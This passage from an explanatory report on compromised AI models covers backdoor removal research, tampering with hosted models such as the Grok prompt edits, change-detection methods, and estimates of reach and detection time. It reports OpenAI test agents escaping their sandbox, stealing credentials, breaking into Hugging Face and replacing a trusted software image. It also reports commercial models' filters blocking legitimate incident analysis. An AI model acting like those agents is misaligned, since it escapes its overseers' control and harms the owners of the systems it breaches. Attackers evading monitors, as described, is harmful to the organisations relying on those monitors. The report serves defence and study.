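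In a snapshot of the results for language models, the best team reached 0.52. The two entries that weakened the triggers most also left the models with MMLU scores of about 25% and 23%. MMLU has four options per question, so these models did no better than guessing, and a hospital couldn't use them even if the backdoor were gone.

Reese and colleagues call complete removal unsolved because defenders can't be certain that a repaired model is clean. Testing the known trigger shows only whether that trigger still works. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could set off the same backdoor, so a repair might block the original trigger and miss its substitutes. Some models in TrojAI also had several backdoors.

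Finding where a backdoor leaves traces doesn't show how to remove it, because the parts of the model that are easiest to detect may not be the ones that cause the behaviour. Khilar restored all the weights that had revealed the trigger to their original values, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features did suppress it.

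*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a newer method, targeted latent adversarial training, which removed backdoors more effectively than earlier training in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. Trainers disturb the model's internal activity to bring out an unwanted behaviour, rather than searching for a prompt that does so, and then train the model to behave well despite the disturbance. This could avoid the main weakness in the Anthropic experiment, where the trainers never found the real trigger. But trainers still have to decide which behaviour to bring out, and they may not think of the one the attacker chose.

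Other researchers try to make an unknown backdoor easier to find or remove. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes that the defender plant a second backdoor and use it against the attacker's, on the premise that the two share internal mechanisms. *From Poisoned to Aware* trains a poisoned model to output its own trigger, which the defender can then use to repair the model.

After an incident, investigators may already know what the model did, which these methods don't assume, but they still need to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tested this situation with triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods recovered the trigger in toy examples but failed in more realistic ones. Investigators may do better by saving the full input that preceded the strange behaviour and removing parts of it until the behaviour stops.

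### Clean the model or replace it?

Replacing the model is usually safer than trying to remove the backdoor when a trustworthy version exists. If someone altered a downloaded copy, the organisation can return to the developer's original and check its signature. If the developer's own version has the backdoor, the organisation needs a release from before the compromise, a different model, or a version the developer has retrained on clean data. A different model may have learned from the same poisoned source, so the organisation should test it with the trigger if the trigger is known.

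Replacing a compromised model is easier if the organisation has prepared for it. A bank that fine-tuned the model can repeat the work on a clean one if it kept its training data and settings. If it kept only the finished weights, it would have to rebuild the dataset first, which would make cleaning the old model more tempting. The bank also needs to test any replacement on its real tasks, since a new model can make new mistakes.

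Cleaning makes more sense as a temporary measure, when stopping the model would do serious harm and no replacement is ready. A hospital might let a repaired model summarise routine letters that staff check, but not give it passwords or let it run commands. Before relying on the repair, the hospital should test the model with the known trigger and many variations of it, and check that it still does its normal work well.

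An organisation that runs its own copy can also monitor the model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites controlled experiments in which simple monitors, built without using the trigger, detected with an AUC above 0.99 that a model was about to misbehave. An attacker who knew about the monitor might be able to train a backdoor that avoids it, so the restrictions on what the model can do should stay in place.

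Whichever option it chooses, the organisation should keep an offline copy of the compromised model. If another organisation finds the trigger months later, investigators can use that copy to check whether both organisations' models had the same backdoor, then search the old logs for times when it was active.

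## What happens when a hosted model is altered at the provider?

If someone changes a hosted model at the provider, the customer has no file to scan and no hash to compare. The customer's next request goes to the altered service.

### What someone could change, and for whom

An answer from a hosted model depends on more than the weights. Someone with the right access could tamper with any of these parts of the service:

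| Part of the service | What it does | Example of a harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model responds | A copy with a backdoor replaces the original |
| System prompt | Gives the model the provider's standing instructions | A new line tells the model to push one political view |
| Routing | Sends each request to a server and a copy of the model | One customer's requests go to an altered copy |
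| Decoding settings | Control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities | Answers become erratic |
| Filters | Block certain requests or answers | Warnings about a dangerous drug disappear |

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists insiders, bad updates and a compromised supply chain as possible sources of malicious changes. An insider may already have the permission to edit the system prompt that an outside intruder would have to steal. A routine update to a supplier's software can also introduce a malicious change, as happened to LiteLLM's users.

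A change to a shared part of the service affects every customer at once. But the provider's software identifies which account sent each request, so someone who controls the routing could send only one bank's requests to an altered copy of the model. Other banks would see nothing wrong, and the affected bank's complaint would look like a local problem.

The system prompt is the easiest part to change because it is ordinary text. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites two computer scientists who said that editing the prompt is how you would change a chatbot's output very quickly if you didn't care about side effects.

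### The Grok edit of May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. The new prompt instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI called the change unauthorised.

Users noticed because Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show and asked Grok whether it was true (Associated Press report in Newsday, 2025). Grok replied by discussing attacks on white farmers. Golbeck concluded that someone had hard-coded the answer, because a chatbot's replies normally vary and these made nearly identical points. Golbeck also thought the person had made a mistake that caused the answer to appear far more often than intended.

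If Golbeck is right, this mistake explains why people noticed so quickly. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa would have been much harder to distinguish from ordinary bias in the model.

The behaviour lasted a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). No published account gives the exact time of the reversal, but xAI fixed Grok the same day, so the edit was in place for less than 21 hours. Platformer reports that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it posted a statement late on Thursday, by which time many of the replies had been deleted.

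VentureBeat printed the statement in full. It said that the change had circumvented xAI's review process for prompts, and it promised three measures:

- xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change.
- Additional checks would stop employees from changing the prompt without review.
- A team would be on duty around the clock to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed.

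The statement left out who had made the change and the exact wording of the new text. Publishing the prompts is useful, but outsiders still have to trust that the published text is the one Grok receives.

Users had also discovered an earlier edit of this kind. In February 2025, an employee changed Grok's instructions without asking anyone at the company, and for a short time Grok couldn't name Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation.

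An accident in July looked much the same from outside. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) describes an update that added old instructions to Grok by mistake. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. xAI noticed the problem the next morning, but the update stayed in place for 16 hours, until the company switched the bot off. Its staff then tested different versions of the instructions to find the lines responsible.

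### Three accidental faults at Anthropic

Most changes are less obvious than Grok's, and a series of faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025 shows how long such changes can last. The faults were accidental, but they are useful for comparison because Anthropic measured their effects and published the results.

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), Anthropic's account of the faults, traces the first to 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers meant for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

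The effect was uneven. About 30% of the people using Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong server. The routing was "sticky", so a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Customers who reached Sonnet 4 through Amazon's or Google's cloud service were much less affected. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Two banks using the same model through different companies could therefore have disagreed about whether anything was wrong.

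The other two faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code. The other sometimes made the software discard the most probable next token.

Anthropic reversed the change behind the stray characters on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September. It fixed the third fault for one model the same day and for another on 12 September. The last repair reached all platforms by 18 September.

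Anthropic's public account of the faults changed over eight days. *Model output quality* (2025), the record on its status page, said on 9 September that the company had found and resolved two issues. It added another affected model on 12 September, and the full report on 17 September described three faults. A customer that checked its records against only the first announcement would have missed some of the affected answers.

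### Why complaints didn't become a diagnosis

Many users were complaining of a decline by late August, but Anthropic's tests didn't show one. One reason was that Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a test that checks only the final result can miss it. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, particularly those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that this kept engineers from examining the interactions needed to reproduce the faults.

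The complaints were also inconsistent, because the three faults caused different symptoms on different hardware. The token fault was especially confusing, since the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result.

Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day the routing fault got worse. But Anthropic had no clear way to match user reports with recent changes to its systems, and its staff didn't immediately connect the two. The Decoder reports that users speculated that Anthropic was limiting the quality of answers or had secretly changed the model.

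The first fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for 24 days before it grew. An attacker who altered a similarly small share of requests might also have gone unnoticed for weeks, though a deliberate change could be easier or harder to notice, depending on what it did to the answers.

After these faults Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous quality checks on its live systems. Seven months later it had to explain another decline. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made itself in March and April 2026, again with no attacker involved:

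- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make the tool faster. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March it released an update that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
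- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Coding quality fell, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. The system prompt line had gone through weeks of testing without a visible problem. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. A malicious line with an equally small effect could pass the same checks, though a reviewer might notice it by reading the prompt.

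The next table compares how long six of these changes stayed in place.

| Change | Cause | Time in place |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's political instruction, May 2025 | Unauthorised edit | Less than 21 hours |
| Grok's old instructions, July 2025 | Accident | 16 hours |
| Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers, 2025 | Accident | 30 days until the fix, up to 44 until it reached every platform |
| Stray characters in Sonnet 4's answers, 2025 | Accident | 8 days |
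| Claude Code's lost reasoning, 2026 | Accident | 15 days |
| Claude Code's length limit, 2026 | Product decision with an unexpected effect | 4 days |

The two changes that produced outrageous public posts lasted less than a day, and the quieter ones lasted from four days to over a month. These are only six cases from two companies, and they include only changes that somebody noticed.

### How a customer can test for a change

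Customers can check a hosted model for changes themselves, but comparing its answers word for word with those of a trusted copy doesn't work. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports sending 100 prompts to several services with random sampling turned off. The answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same models. Small differences in hardware and software were probably enough to cause the mismatches.

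A customer can instead compare many answers at once:

1. While the service seems healthy, send a few fixed prompts many times and save the answers.
2. Later, send the same prompts again and save the new answers.
3. Measure how much the two sets differ.
4. Mix all the answers together, split them at random into two groups and measure the difference again. Repeat this about 1,000 times.
5. If fewer than 5% of the random splits differ as much as the real sets do, the service has probably changed.

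With a 5% limit, an unchanged service will still fail about one test in 20. A customer who tested every hour would get around 438 false alarms a year, so continuous monitoring needs a much stricter limit.

The comparison also shows only whether the service has changed since the first set of answers. If an attacker had already altered the model by then, the altered model becomes the baseline. To check whether a service runs the model it advertises, the customer needs a trusted reference, such as a copy of the published weights.

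Some services report the model's probabilities for possible next tokens, which makes testing much cheaper. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour and compared the average probabilities over time. They monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model at a single provider, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly testing would cost about 14 cents a year. But only 23% of the endpoints available to them through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, supplied the probabilities.

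The researchers couldn't confirm what had happened at these endpoints, so the number of false alarms among the 37 is unknown. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI wouldn't share details.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a method that needs only the text of the answers. It looks for prompts where the model is almost equally likely to begin with either of two tokens, A or B. The odds of A over B are:

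odds = e^((a − b) / T)

Here a and b are the model's scores for the two tokens, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. If the scores are equal, each token has a 50% chance. Suppose a small change to the model raises A's score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, A's chance rises only to about 51%. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to over 99%, so a few answers are enough to reveal the change.

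The researchers used this method on 53 endpoints every day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. In one of them, Together AI had begun answering requests for one Mistral model with a larger one, which its public changelog confirmed. The other seven had no such confirmation.

These tests could detect a backdoored model without anyone knowing the trigger, because replacing or retraining a model also slightly changes its answers to unrelated prompts. In laboratory experiments, both tests could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. But the models had at most 9 billion weights, and the 2025 study found that small changes made with adapters were harder to detect. Neither study tested an edit to a few neurons like the one by Zeng and colleagues.

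An alarm also doesn't reveal the cause. The 189 endpoints averaged 0.86 suspected changes per year of monitoring, and most were probably routine updates. A hospital that gets an alarm should ask its provider for an explanation and run more detailed tests before concluding that somebody attacked the model.

### When the change affects only some requests

Testing is much less reliable if the attacker alters only a small share of the answers. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a model's answers with answers from a compressed version of it, a standard text comparison raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same rate as if nothing had changed.

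*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) got better results by checking each answer separately. The method runs the advertised model on the auditor's own computer and measures how unlikely each answer is under that model. It then corrects for differences in the service's settings and counts the answers that remain very unlikely. The researchers collected 143,955 responses from real services. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of the 26 ordinary, honest endpoints.

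How well it detected a substitute depended on how similar the two models were. The table shows the chance of an alarm after 200 requests when a service advertised Qwen3.8-27B but answered some requests with another model.

| Substitute model | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from a different family | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
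| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own service | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last row is worrying for anyone looking for sabotage, because a backdoored copy of a model could be even closer to the original than the model's previous version is. This method might therefore miss the backdoored copy even if that copy answered a quarter of all requests. The method also needs the advertised model's weights, which most customers of closed models can't get.

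Honest services can also cause false alarms, because many add their own system prompt. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these by testing which tool a model chooses when several would do the job equally well. With an added system prompt, the AgentProv test wrongly reported a different model 7% of the time, compared with 67% and 53% for two text-based tests. The AgentProv test also told apart all 630 pairs of different models.

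This is a good way to check which model is running, but it would be a poor way to catch an edit like the one to Grok, because it ignores changes to the system prompt. That suits an auditor looking for a cheaper substitute, but a hospital worried about tampering would also need a test that detects those changes.

Audits have found many services that don't match their advertised model. Wang and colleagues cite a study that flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, and another in which 11 of 24 reseller endpoints failed an identity check. These results are poor evidence of sabotage, because a reseller can save money by supplying a cheaper model, and some of the flagged services may have used different settings.

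Cai and colleagues warn that a provider can recognise likely test prompts and send them to the genuine model. An attacker who controls the provider's systems could do the same. Test prompts that look like ordinary work are harder to recognise. If the attacker targets one customer, the tests also have to come from that customer's account.

Customers have to test the product their staff use. In the 2026 Claude Code case, Anthropic's API, the direct connection for customers' own software, worked normally throughout. A company that monitored only the API would have found nothing wrong while its programmers struggled with Claude Code.

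### What hardware attestation would add

Hardware attestation lets a customer check which software and weights are running without having to infer this from the model's answers. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that protects its contents from the rest of the machine. The chip signs a hash of what it has loaded, and the customer compares that hash with the expected one before sending any data.

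This would reveal swapped weights even if the attacker altered only one answer in a thousand, provided the check covers every server that might handle the customer's requests. It would also work without anyone knowing the trigger. The slowdown seems manageable. When Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model this way with 64 requests at once, it produced about 3% less text per second, and the first token took 16% longer to arrive. With one request at a time, output fell by 15%. The slowdown may differ for larger models spread over many chips.

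Attestation, like a signature on a model file, can't show that the approved version is free of backdoors. The system prompt, routing and filters also need protection, because otherwise someone could make a Grok-style edit without changing the hash of the weights. Anthropic's token fault might also have passed attestation, since it came from software the company had installed on purpose.

A customer can't add attestation without the provider's help. The provider needs suitable chips and has to publish hashes that an independent party can check. For a closed model, that party could be an auditor who has examined the weights. Customers would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

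Cryptographic proofs could avoid this dependence on the chip, but they are still slow. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cite a method that took several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights.

### Reversing the change and checking old answers

Once the provider knows the cause, reversing the change can be quick. Deleting a line from a system prompt should take minutes, and every customer gets the repair without installing anything. Restoring the weights is also fairly simple if the provider kept a clean copy. But a repair to a large service can take much longer to reach everyone. Anthropic, for example, took two weeks to finish rolling out its routing fix.

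If an attacker made the change, the provider also has to remove the attacker's access. Otherwise the attacker can make the change again, perhaps in a way that is harder to notice. A provider that restores service within an hour may not have had time to find out how the attacker got in.

Some customers choose a fixed version of a model to avoid unexpected updates. This helps with routine changes, but someone with enough access to the provider's system could put different weights under the same version name.

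Customers also depend on the provider for most of the evidence. Only the provider can see who edited the system prompt, which servers handled a request and when the change began. It may be slow to share this because it is still investigating or fears lawsuits. Customers may also not believe its explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that after the Claude Code faults, Anthropic had to defend itself against the charge that it hadn't been open with its users.

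The altered answers remain in customers' records after the provider repairs the service. Suppose a bank sent 100,000 requests to a model and about 800 of them (0.8%) went to an altered copy. The bank can't tell which answers are suspect unless the provider can identify the affected requests. Otherwise, it has to check all 100,000 answers or decide which uses were important enough to review.

The bank can make this easier by saving each prompt and answer with the time, the model version, the product used and the provider's request number. It should keep these records on its own systems. xAI's deletion of Grok's replies may have limited their spread on X, but it also removed evidence that outside investigators could have used.

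## How do the four compare on reach, loudness, detection and repair?

The four vectors differ most in how long they are likely to stay hidden and who has to repair the damage. People usually find malicious code in a file within days, and its victims can repair much of the damage themselves. Poisoned data could stay hidden for years, and only the model's developer can remove the cause.

In the table below, "incidents" include the accidental faults at hosted services and the attack on the LiteLLM library. "Inference" means that no incident or experiment has measured the point directly.

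| Compromise vector | Reach | Loudness | Time to detect | Remediation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a model file | A few machines to thousands of downloads (incidents) | Medium to high, because the code leaves traces on the computer and network (incidents) | Minutes to about two weeks (incidents) | Days to rebuild machines and replace credentials, longer to trace stolen access (incidents, inference) |
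| Trojan in the weights | Users of one altered copy and of models derived from it (experiments, inference) | None until triggered, then anything from one extra line of code to an obvious command (experiments) | Possibly months or years (inference) | Quick if a clean original exists, slow if many derived models need tracing (inference) |
| Poisoned training or preference data | One developer's customers, or several developers' (inference) | Low, because false answers look like ordinary mistakes and backdoors need a trigger (experiments) | Possibly years after the poisoning (inference) | Weeks to months of retraining by the developer (inference) |
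| Alteration of a hosted model | One customer to everyone who uses the service (incidents, inference) | A slight drop in quality to a public scandal (incidents) | Hours to about a month (incidents) | Minutes to two weeks to restore the service, longer to check old answers (incidents, inference) |

The detection times for malicious files and hosted models come only from cases that somebody noticed, so some compromises may go undetected for much longer. The other two vectors have no known victims, and their detection times are estimates based on how rarely a trigger might appear.

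### How many organisations would be exposed?

A rough estimate of reach needs three numbers:

exposed organisations = N × m × v

N is the number of organisations in the sector, m is the share of them that use the model, and v is the share of those users that have the affected version.

Take an imaginary sector of 1,000 financial firms. In a worldwide survey, Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 15% of firms used models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights. Suppose 15% of the 1,000 firms run their own copies of one open-weight model. An attacker replaces the file on the official page, and a tenth of those firms download it before anyone notices:

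1,000 × 0.15 × 0.10 = 15 firms

The other 135 firms still have clean copies. If the backdoor had been in the release from the start, and 60% of users had moved to that release, 90 firms would be exposed. Firms that update slowly are safer in both cases, although slow updating leaves them open to other attacks.

For a hosted model, suppose the provider is as popular as OpenAI, which 76% of the surveyed firms used. If half of its customers use the altered model, m is 0.38. The provider changes the service for all of them at once, so v is 1:

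1,000 × 0.38 × 1 = 380 firms

If a quarter of these firms reach the model through a cloud company that runs a separate, clean copy, the number falls to 285. If the attacker sends only one bank's requests to the altered copy, it falls to one. For downloaded copies, v depends largely on when users update, while an attacker who controls the routing of a hosted model can choose it.

Altering only a few answers can still affect many firms. If a random 0.8% of requests go to an altered copy of the model, a firm that sends 500 requests a day has a 98% chance of getting at least one altered answer on the first day (1 − 0.992^500). Real routing may keep sending the same users to the same server, which would expose fewer firms but give each more altered answers.

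Poisoned data can affect several developers, and their market shares can't simply be added because a firm may use more than one. In the Cambridge survey, 76% of firms used OpenAI's models and 57% used Google's, so at least 33% used both, and between 76% and 100% used at least one. If the same poisoned data compromised models from both developers, the share of firms exposed would be lower than the share using either developer, because some would use unaffected models.

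### How much do UK firms depend on the same providers?

The formula counts organisations, but some of them use AI for far more important work than others. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports results from the latest survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published on 26 October 2026. Outside suppliers provided 39% of all the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024. Among systems that firms rated as high materiality, meaning especially important, the share rose from 35% to 53%.

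About 7% of all systems were high materiality. The share was roughly 9.5% for third-party systems and 5.4% for the firms' own. A compromised supplier is therefore more likely to affect important work than the overall third-party share of 39% suggests.

The systems are also unevenly distributed. Ten firms accounted for 43% of them, while almost half the firms reported ten or fewer systems each. A compromise that reached only those ten firms would involve few organisations but could affect a large part of the sector's work.

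The effect of a compromise also depends on what a firm's agents can do. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents. Most used them to support decisions, but 46% had agents that could act within set rules, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. If the 46% figure held for the 90 firms in the example above, about 41 would have an agent that could act on a malicious command. The others could still get bad advice or faulty code.

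Cloud computing is highly concentrated. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in 2026, up from 73% in the Bank of England's 2024 survey. The 44% figure for the top three model suppliers dates from 2024. The regulators warn against comparing the surveys closely because the firms and questions differed.

These percentages can't be used as m in the formula, because they are based on relationships with suppliers, not on the number of firms that use a particular model. Cloud concentration matters most when an attacker breaks into the cloud company itself, because the attacker may then be able to reach several models.

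UK regulators can now oversee some of these companies directly. The Treasury has designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, and oversight was due to start on 13 July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, which many firms use, aren't on the list. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warns that common technologies and providers are deepening connections across the financial system.

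### Could the intruders at Hugging Face have altered model files?

AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to their test tasks. They could probably have altered some model files, but there is no evidence that they did.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users and confirmed that their accounts had write access to the platform. Someone with write access to an account can normally replace the files in its repositories. The possible damage would depend on which models those accounts controlled. A hobbyist's account might reach a few dozen people, while a major developer's could reach much of a sector. The agents did write to the platform, where they published datasets of their own.

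They also got further into Hugging Face's internal systems and changed one private source code repository. Nobody merged or released that change. In its first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, the apps that users host on the site, and said it had verified that its own published software was clean.

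The statement about models is weaker than the one about software. A limited set of software packages is much easier to verify than the files in millions of public repositories, many of which their owners legitimately change. Dubach makes the related point in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised release doesn't show that the intruders lacked write access.

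The agents probably left the models alone, because changing someone else's model wouldn't have helped them find test answers. But an attacker with the same access who wanted to plant a backdoor would have had a much better opportunity than someone uploading a lookalike model. A firm that recorded a model's hash before July can compare it with the current file's hash, which is stronger evidence about that model than a general statement from the hub.

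### How long until somebody notices?

Time to detect depends on how often a compromise produces a visible sign and how likely people are to recognise it. Suppose signs appear at an average rate of r per day, and somebody recognises each one with probability d. On average it takes 1/d signs before somebody recognises one, and the signs come 1/r days apart. So:

mean wait = 1 / (rd)

If organisations load a malicious file 500 times a day and somebody recognises the attack 2% of the time, detection takes an average of 1 / (500 × 0.02) = 0.1 days, or 2.4 hours. If a backdoor's trigger appears once a month and somebody recognises the result 1% of the time, detection takes an average of 100 months, or more than eight years.

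A hosted model can fall anywhere between these examples. If it gives 8,000 altered answers a day but users recognise only one in 100,000 as a sign of a real problem, the first recognition takes 12.5 days on average.

Detection time depends heavily on luck. In the example with the monthly trigger, there is a 10% chance that somebody recognises the problem within 11 months, but a 50% chance that nobody does for almost six years. One quick discovery is therefore weak evidence of how long the next one will take.

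Sharing information helps too. If 50 hospitals each meet the trigger once a month, the mean wait until one of them recognises it falls to two months, but the other 49 benefit only if that hospital tells them. Combining the hospitals' reports may also raise d.

The formula assumes that each sign has the same, independent chance of being recognised, which is often wrong. A reviewer who misses an extra line of code once may miss it every time because it looks normal to them. But a second strange command in a week may worry staff who ignored the first.

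Differences between organisations matter even more. In the UK survey, only about half of the firms that answered the detailed questions reported ongoing monitoring of their AI. Suppose half the firms in a sector have a 2% chance of recognising each trigger and the other half have no chance. The average is still 1%, but with one trigger a month, firms in the first half take 50 months on average to find the problem, and firms in the second half never find it on their own.

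With a date trigger, r is zero until the date arrives. The full wait is the dormant period plus the mean wait after that date. The second part may be very short because many organisations see signs at once.

Finding the cause of a problem can take much longer than noticing it. The events around the Hugging Face intrusion are an example, though they didn't involve a compromised model. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were behaving unexpectedly in a security test, but the staff on duty advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal software store. It fixed what it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. Other agents then used a different flaw to get out, and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

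Hugging Face discovered the intrusion within days but didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. The companies had to compare their evidence to see that they were investigating the same incident.

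### Does the attacker's aim matter more than the vector?

An attacker can use any of the four vectors loudly or quietly, which is a good objection to giving each one its own level of loudness. The political edit to Grok became public within hours, while a change to less than 1% of a model's requests could go unnoticed for weeks. A backdoor can make an agent delete every file or slightly change one drug dose. Two attacks through the same vector can easily differ more in loudness than two vectors do.

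The objection is largely right about loudness, which is why several ranges in the table are so wide. But the vector still limits what evidence exists and who holds it. This is easiest to see by keeping the aim the same. Suppose an attacker wants to steal a bank's customer records:

- **Malicious code in a file** has to run on one of the bank's computers and send the records out. The bank's own logs can show both steps.
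- **A trojan in an agent's weights** makes the agent send the records. The bank can see the command and the connection, but a trace of the cause exists only in the weights. If the bank runs its own copy, it can preserve the weights for investigators.
- **Poisoned data** can produce exactly the same command. This time the evidence of how the backdoor got there is in the developer's training data, which the bank normally can't inspect.
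- **Alteration at the provider** may leave the bank with no evidence at all. The bank sends customer records to the model as part of its normal work, and an intruder can copy them from the provider's servers.

In all four attacks, a careful attacker can leave smaller traces but can't move all of them from one organisation to another. The attacker's aim is therefore a better guide than the vector to how loud an attack will be, though the vector is more useful for working out whom investigators need to ask.

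For many firms, that will be a supplier. Only 24% of the firms in the UK survey said they had deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. Wraight reports that 81% relied on assurances from suppliers and on contracts. A contract can require a supplier to preserve logs and share them after an incident, but the firm has to agree this in advance. The firm also needs to know which other companies the supplier depends on, because the relevant logs may belong to one of them.

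### Why does repair take so different an amount of time?

Damage grows differently under each vector. When malicious code steals a password, most of the harm may come from the first theft, and loading the same file 100 more times on the same computer adds little. When a model gives false answers, each day adds more answers that somebody has to check. A quiet distortion therefore takes much more work to repair if it goes undetected for a long time, even if each false answer is minor.

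If a hosted model is compromised, only its provider has to act. Poisoned data requires action from one or more developers, and a compromised downloaded copy requires action from every user.

Responders may also need an AI model to do the repair. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse after the intrusion. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally have taken days.

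Hugging Face recommends having such a model checked and ready before an incident. If the incident involves a compromised model, the responders' model should also be unrelated to it. Otherwise the two could share a backdoor that affects the investigation, for instance by making the responders' model leave a relevant command out of a summary.

### What if an attack uses more than one vector?

A real attack may span several rows of the table. For example, an attacker could poison public data and so put a backdoor in a developer's weights, which then reach customers both as a download and through several hosts. To estimate the reach, responders have to count the organisations exposed through all these routes, counting each one only once, and they have to plan the repair from the earliest point of tampering.

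A loud attack can also lead to a quiet one. An attacker who uses malware to steal a developer's publishing credentials might then put a backdoor in the developer's next release. Defenders might detect the malware within hours, and this could make them too confident that they had stopped the attack.

Tampering can also happen at an organisation's internal store of approved files. During the July tests, OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted software image in the company's own store, so later requests could have returned the agents' version. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had used the replacement. A bank that keeps models in a similar store could download a clean file, approve it and still give its staff an altered one. The reach would be limited to that bank, but comparing the hub's file with the developer's hash wouldn't reveal the change, so the bank would have to check the copy its computers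 load.

### When does switching to another model fail?

Switching fails when the replacement shares the part that the attacker changed. This can happen in several ways:

- **The same weights.** Another host runs the same compromised release.
- **The same base model.** Two suppliers sell products with different names, but both fine-tuned the same compromised model.
- **The same data.** Two developers trained unrelated models on the same poisoned pages or examples.
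- **The same teacher.** One model learned from another's answers. A distortion could easily spread this way. A backdoor is less likely to, unless the teacher's prompts happened to contain the trigger.
- **The same connecting software.** A company may reach several models through one library such as LiteLLM. If the malware is in the library, changing the model doesn't remove it.
- **The same cloud company.** An intruder there might be able to alter both models.

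Using a second brand of model may give little protection if both brands share a base model. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose each of two models has a one in 1,000 chance of being compromised. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both are compromised is one in a million. If the models share a base, and there is a 50% chance that the second is compromised when the first is, the chance that both are compromised rises to one in 2,000, which is 500 times higher.

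At least a third of the firms in the Cambridge survey already used both OpenAI and Google, though possibly for different tasks. A bank that uses one for coding and the other for customer service would still have to test the new model, adapt its software and train its staff before it could replace one with the other.

Before relying on a backup, a firm should ask both suppliers which base model they use, where it runs and which outside datasets they trained on. Suppliers may refuse to answer the last question. Even complete answers may miss a shared source, because two developers can collect the same web page without knowing it.

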